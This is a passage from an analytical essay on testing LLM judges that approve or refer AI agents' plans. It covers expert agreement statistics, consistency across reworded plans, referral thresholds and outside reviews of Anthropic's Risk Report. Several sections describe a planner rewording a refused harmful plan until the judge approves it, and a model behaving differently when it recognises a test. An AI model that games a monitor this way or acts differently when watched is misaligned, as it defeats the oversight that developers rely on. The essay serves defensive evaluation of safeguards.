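*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models rated 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. The raters answered 21 questions, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that gives partial credit when two ratings are close.

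The median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model also tended to agree with the experts on the questions where they agreed with one another (correlation 0.67), while the crowdworkers did so much less (0.17).

This is a good result for the model, but it doesn't quite show that Gemini rated as well as an expert. Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the median of the three experts' ratings, but compared individual experts with one another. A median is less affected by one person's odd rating, so it is easier to agree with. A fairer test would leave out each expert in turn and check whether the model or that expert agreed better with the other two.

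Experts agreed more on clear questions. They had a kappa of 0.77 on whether the supporter gave practical advice, but only 0.29 on whether a response communicated understanding of the other person's experiences and feelings. The same may be true of plans. "Will this destroy the only copy of a record from the last two years?" should get more consistent answers than "Is this outcome good?" If experts have a low kappa even on the specific question, a judge's agreement with one of them is weak evidence that the judge is reliable, and the gate should refer such plans.

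### Consistency across versions

A judge should also get the same plan right every time, however the predictor describes it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for this kind of reliability on 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four related questions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 percent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and related questions.

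These questions have definite answers, and a model's moral verdicts might be less consistent. But each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the results overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. A judge that reads only text would not make those mistakes, but an outcome predictor that reads a computer screen could make them and include them in the description it gives the judge.

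Developers could test a judge in the same way by writing four descriptions of each outcome and giving credit only if all four verdicts are right. A judge that is right 97 percent of the time would get credit for 88.5 percent of outcomes (0.97⁴) if its errors were independent, and for 97 percent if it always made its mistakes on the same outcomes. The stricter score matters more for a gate that lets the planner try again, because if the planner submits a harmful plan in four different wordings, one wrong verdict is enough to let it through.

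### Tests that resemble real use

A realistic test needs descriptions from the actual predictor and plans from the actual planner whose work the judge will check. If the planner can revise refused plans, the test should include its revisions. A developer can then compare the judge's miss rate on first attempts with its miss rate on later ones. A large rise would mean the planner was finding bad plans that the judge misses.

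Even a realistic test may not predict how a model behaves in use if the model recognizes it as a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's automated behavioral audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts, signs inside the model linked awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

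Those tests examined how the model acted, not how it judged plans, but a judge could also be stricter during a test. A company can measure this by mixing harmful plans into the gate's ordinary work, with a safeguard that stops them from running even if the judge approves them. If the judge catches 98 percent of harmful plans in an announced test but 90 percent of the hidden ones, the company should rely on the 90 percent figure.

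### Sending uncertain cases to people

*Calibrating LLM Judges* recommends calibrated confidence partly because it lets a system reserve human review for uncertain decisions. If the gate refers every verdict with less than 90 percent confidence, it refers 400 of the 1,000 verdicts from the judge in the first table, including 115 of its 175 mistakes. The other 60 are not reviewed because the judge's confidence in them was 99 percent. The error rate to measure is therefore the one among the 600 verdicts that the gate doesn't refer, which is 10 percent here.

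Which plans are worth referring to a reviewer depends on the loss assigned to a review. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a missed harm as 99 and a review as 0.2, and the reviewer is always right. If p is the probability of harm, referring a plan is better than approving it when 0.2 < 99p, which means p is above about 0.2 percent. Referring is better than refusing when 0.2 < 1 − p, which means p is below 80 percent. Under these assumptions, nearly every doubtful plan should go to the reviewer.

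If the reviewer misses 10 percent of harmful plans, the expected loss from a referral becomes 0.2 + 9.9p, and referring is better than refusing only when p is below about 7 percent. The gate should refuse riskier plans outright, because the chance that the reviewer will wrongly approve them is too high. So the company needs to know how accurate its reviewers are before it can set the judge's thresholds.

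### Less authority over irreversible harm

The threshold for refusing a plan falls as the possible loss grows. If a missed harm is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm, the gate should refuse any plan whose probability of harm is above 0.01 percent. The judge's calibration is hard to check at that level. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need to examine about 30,000 independent plans that the judge had rated this safe, and find none harmful, to show that fewer than one in 10,000 such plans are harmful.

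Few companies could run such a test, so it makes sense to let the judge refuse plans that could do irreversible harm or refer them to a person, but not approve them by itself. On the server with the full disk, the judge could allow the agent to move the logs to cheap storage, but a person would have to approve deleting the only copy. A backup isn't good evidence that a deletion can be undone until someone has tried to restore files from it, so the company can also test this by restoring some files and timing how long it takes.

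Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction about catastrophic harm from its models. It argues separately that safeguards are likely to mitigate reversible threats and that they are likely to mitigate irreversible ones. It also distinguishes measures that block an action from monitoring that lets it proceed. Such monitoring may detect a deletion only after the logs are gone.

### What outside evaluators concluded

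In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim in that report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

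Anyone assessing a gate has to make the same distinction between a low risk and a good safeguard. The expected number of missed harms is

number of plans × share that are harmful × miss rate.

Five missed harms in 100,000 plans could mean that one plan in 1,000 is harmful and the judge misses 5 percent of the harmful plans, or that one in 10,000 is harmful and the judge misses half. If the company then installs a new planner and one plan in 100 is harmful, the first judge will miss about 50 harmful plans in the next 100,000, and the second will miss about 500. To find out which judge it has, the company must test it on plans known to be harmful.

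An outside evaluator also needs access to the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it redacted nothing. METR had much more access for two assessments in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't fully check how METR reached its conclusions.

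Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they rarely make standardized claims about risk that anyone could verify. There is also no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Claims about a gate can be much easier to check. If a company says its judge misses fewer than 1 percent of deletions that would destroy a required record, an evaluator can write 300 such deletions, keep them secret from the company, and count how many the judge misses.

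### Improving on the existing check

These conditions may be too strict if a judge only needs to do better than what it replaces. In the earlier example, a company whose agents now run with no check would let all 100 harmful plans through. A judge that stops 95 of them could be a big improvement, even if nobody can show that its miss rate is below 1 percent.

The case is stronger because human checks are often poor. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews research on exam grading and cites a study in which 28 graders using the same scoring guide showed almost no agreement and were inconsistent when they regraded the same work. In a British clinical exam for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass or fail result in 25. The paper concludes that any examiner, human or AI, needs validation. Reviewing a server command isn't like grading an exam, but a company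 that has never measured its administrators' miss rate shouldn't assume it is low.

The weaker standard is also easier to test. Suppose an administrator misses 20 percent of harmful plans and wrongly rejects 1 percent of acceptable ones, while the judge misses 5 percent and wrongly rejects 2 percent. A test with 100 harmful plans would usually be enough to show that the judge misses fewer. If 100 of every 100,000 plans are harmful, the judge would catch 15 more harmful plans and wrongly reject 999 more acceptable ones. It would therefore be the better check if missing a harmful plan is more than about 67 times as bad as rejecting an acceptable one.

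However, a faster check can increase how much work the agents do. If the administrator had time to review only 1,000 plans a week, about one would be harmful, and the expected number of missed harms would be 0.2. If the company replaces the administrator with the judge and lets its agents carry out 100,000 plans a week, the expected number rises to 5, which is 25 times as many, even though the judge is only a quarter as likely to miss a harmful plan.

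The extra work may be worth that, but the comparison with the administrator doesn't show that it is. The weaker standard is most convincing when the judge replaces an existing check on the same kinds of plans, at about the same volume. A company that wants to use the judge to justify letting its agents carry out more plans, or more dangerous ones, needs to estimate the total harm that would get through.
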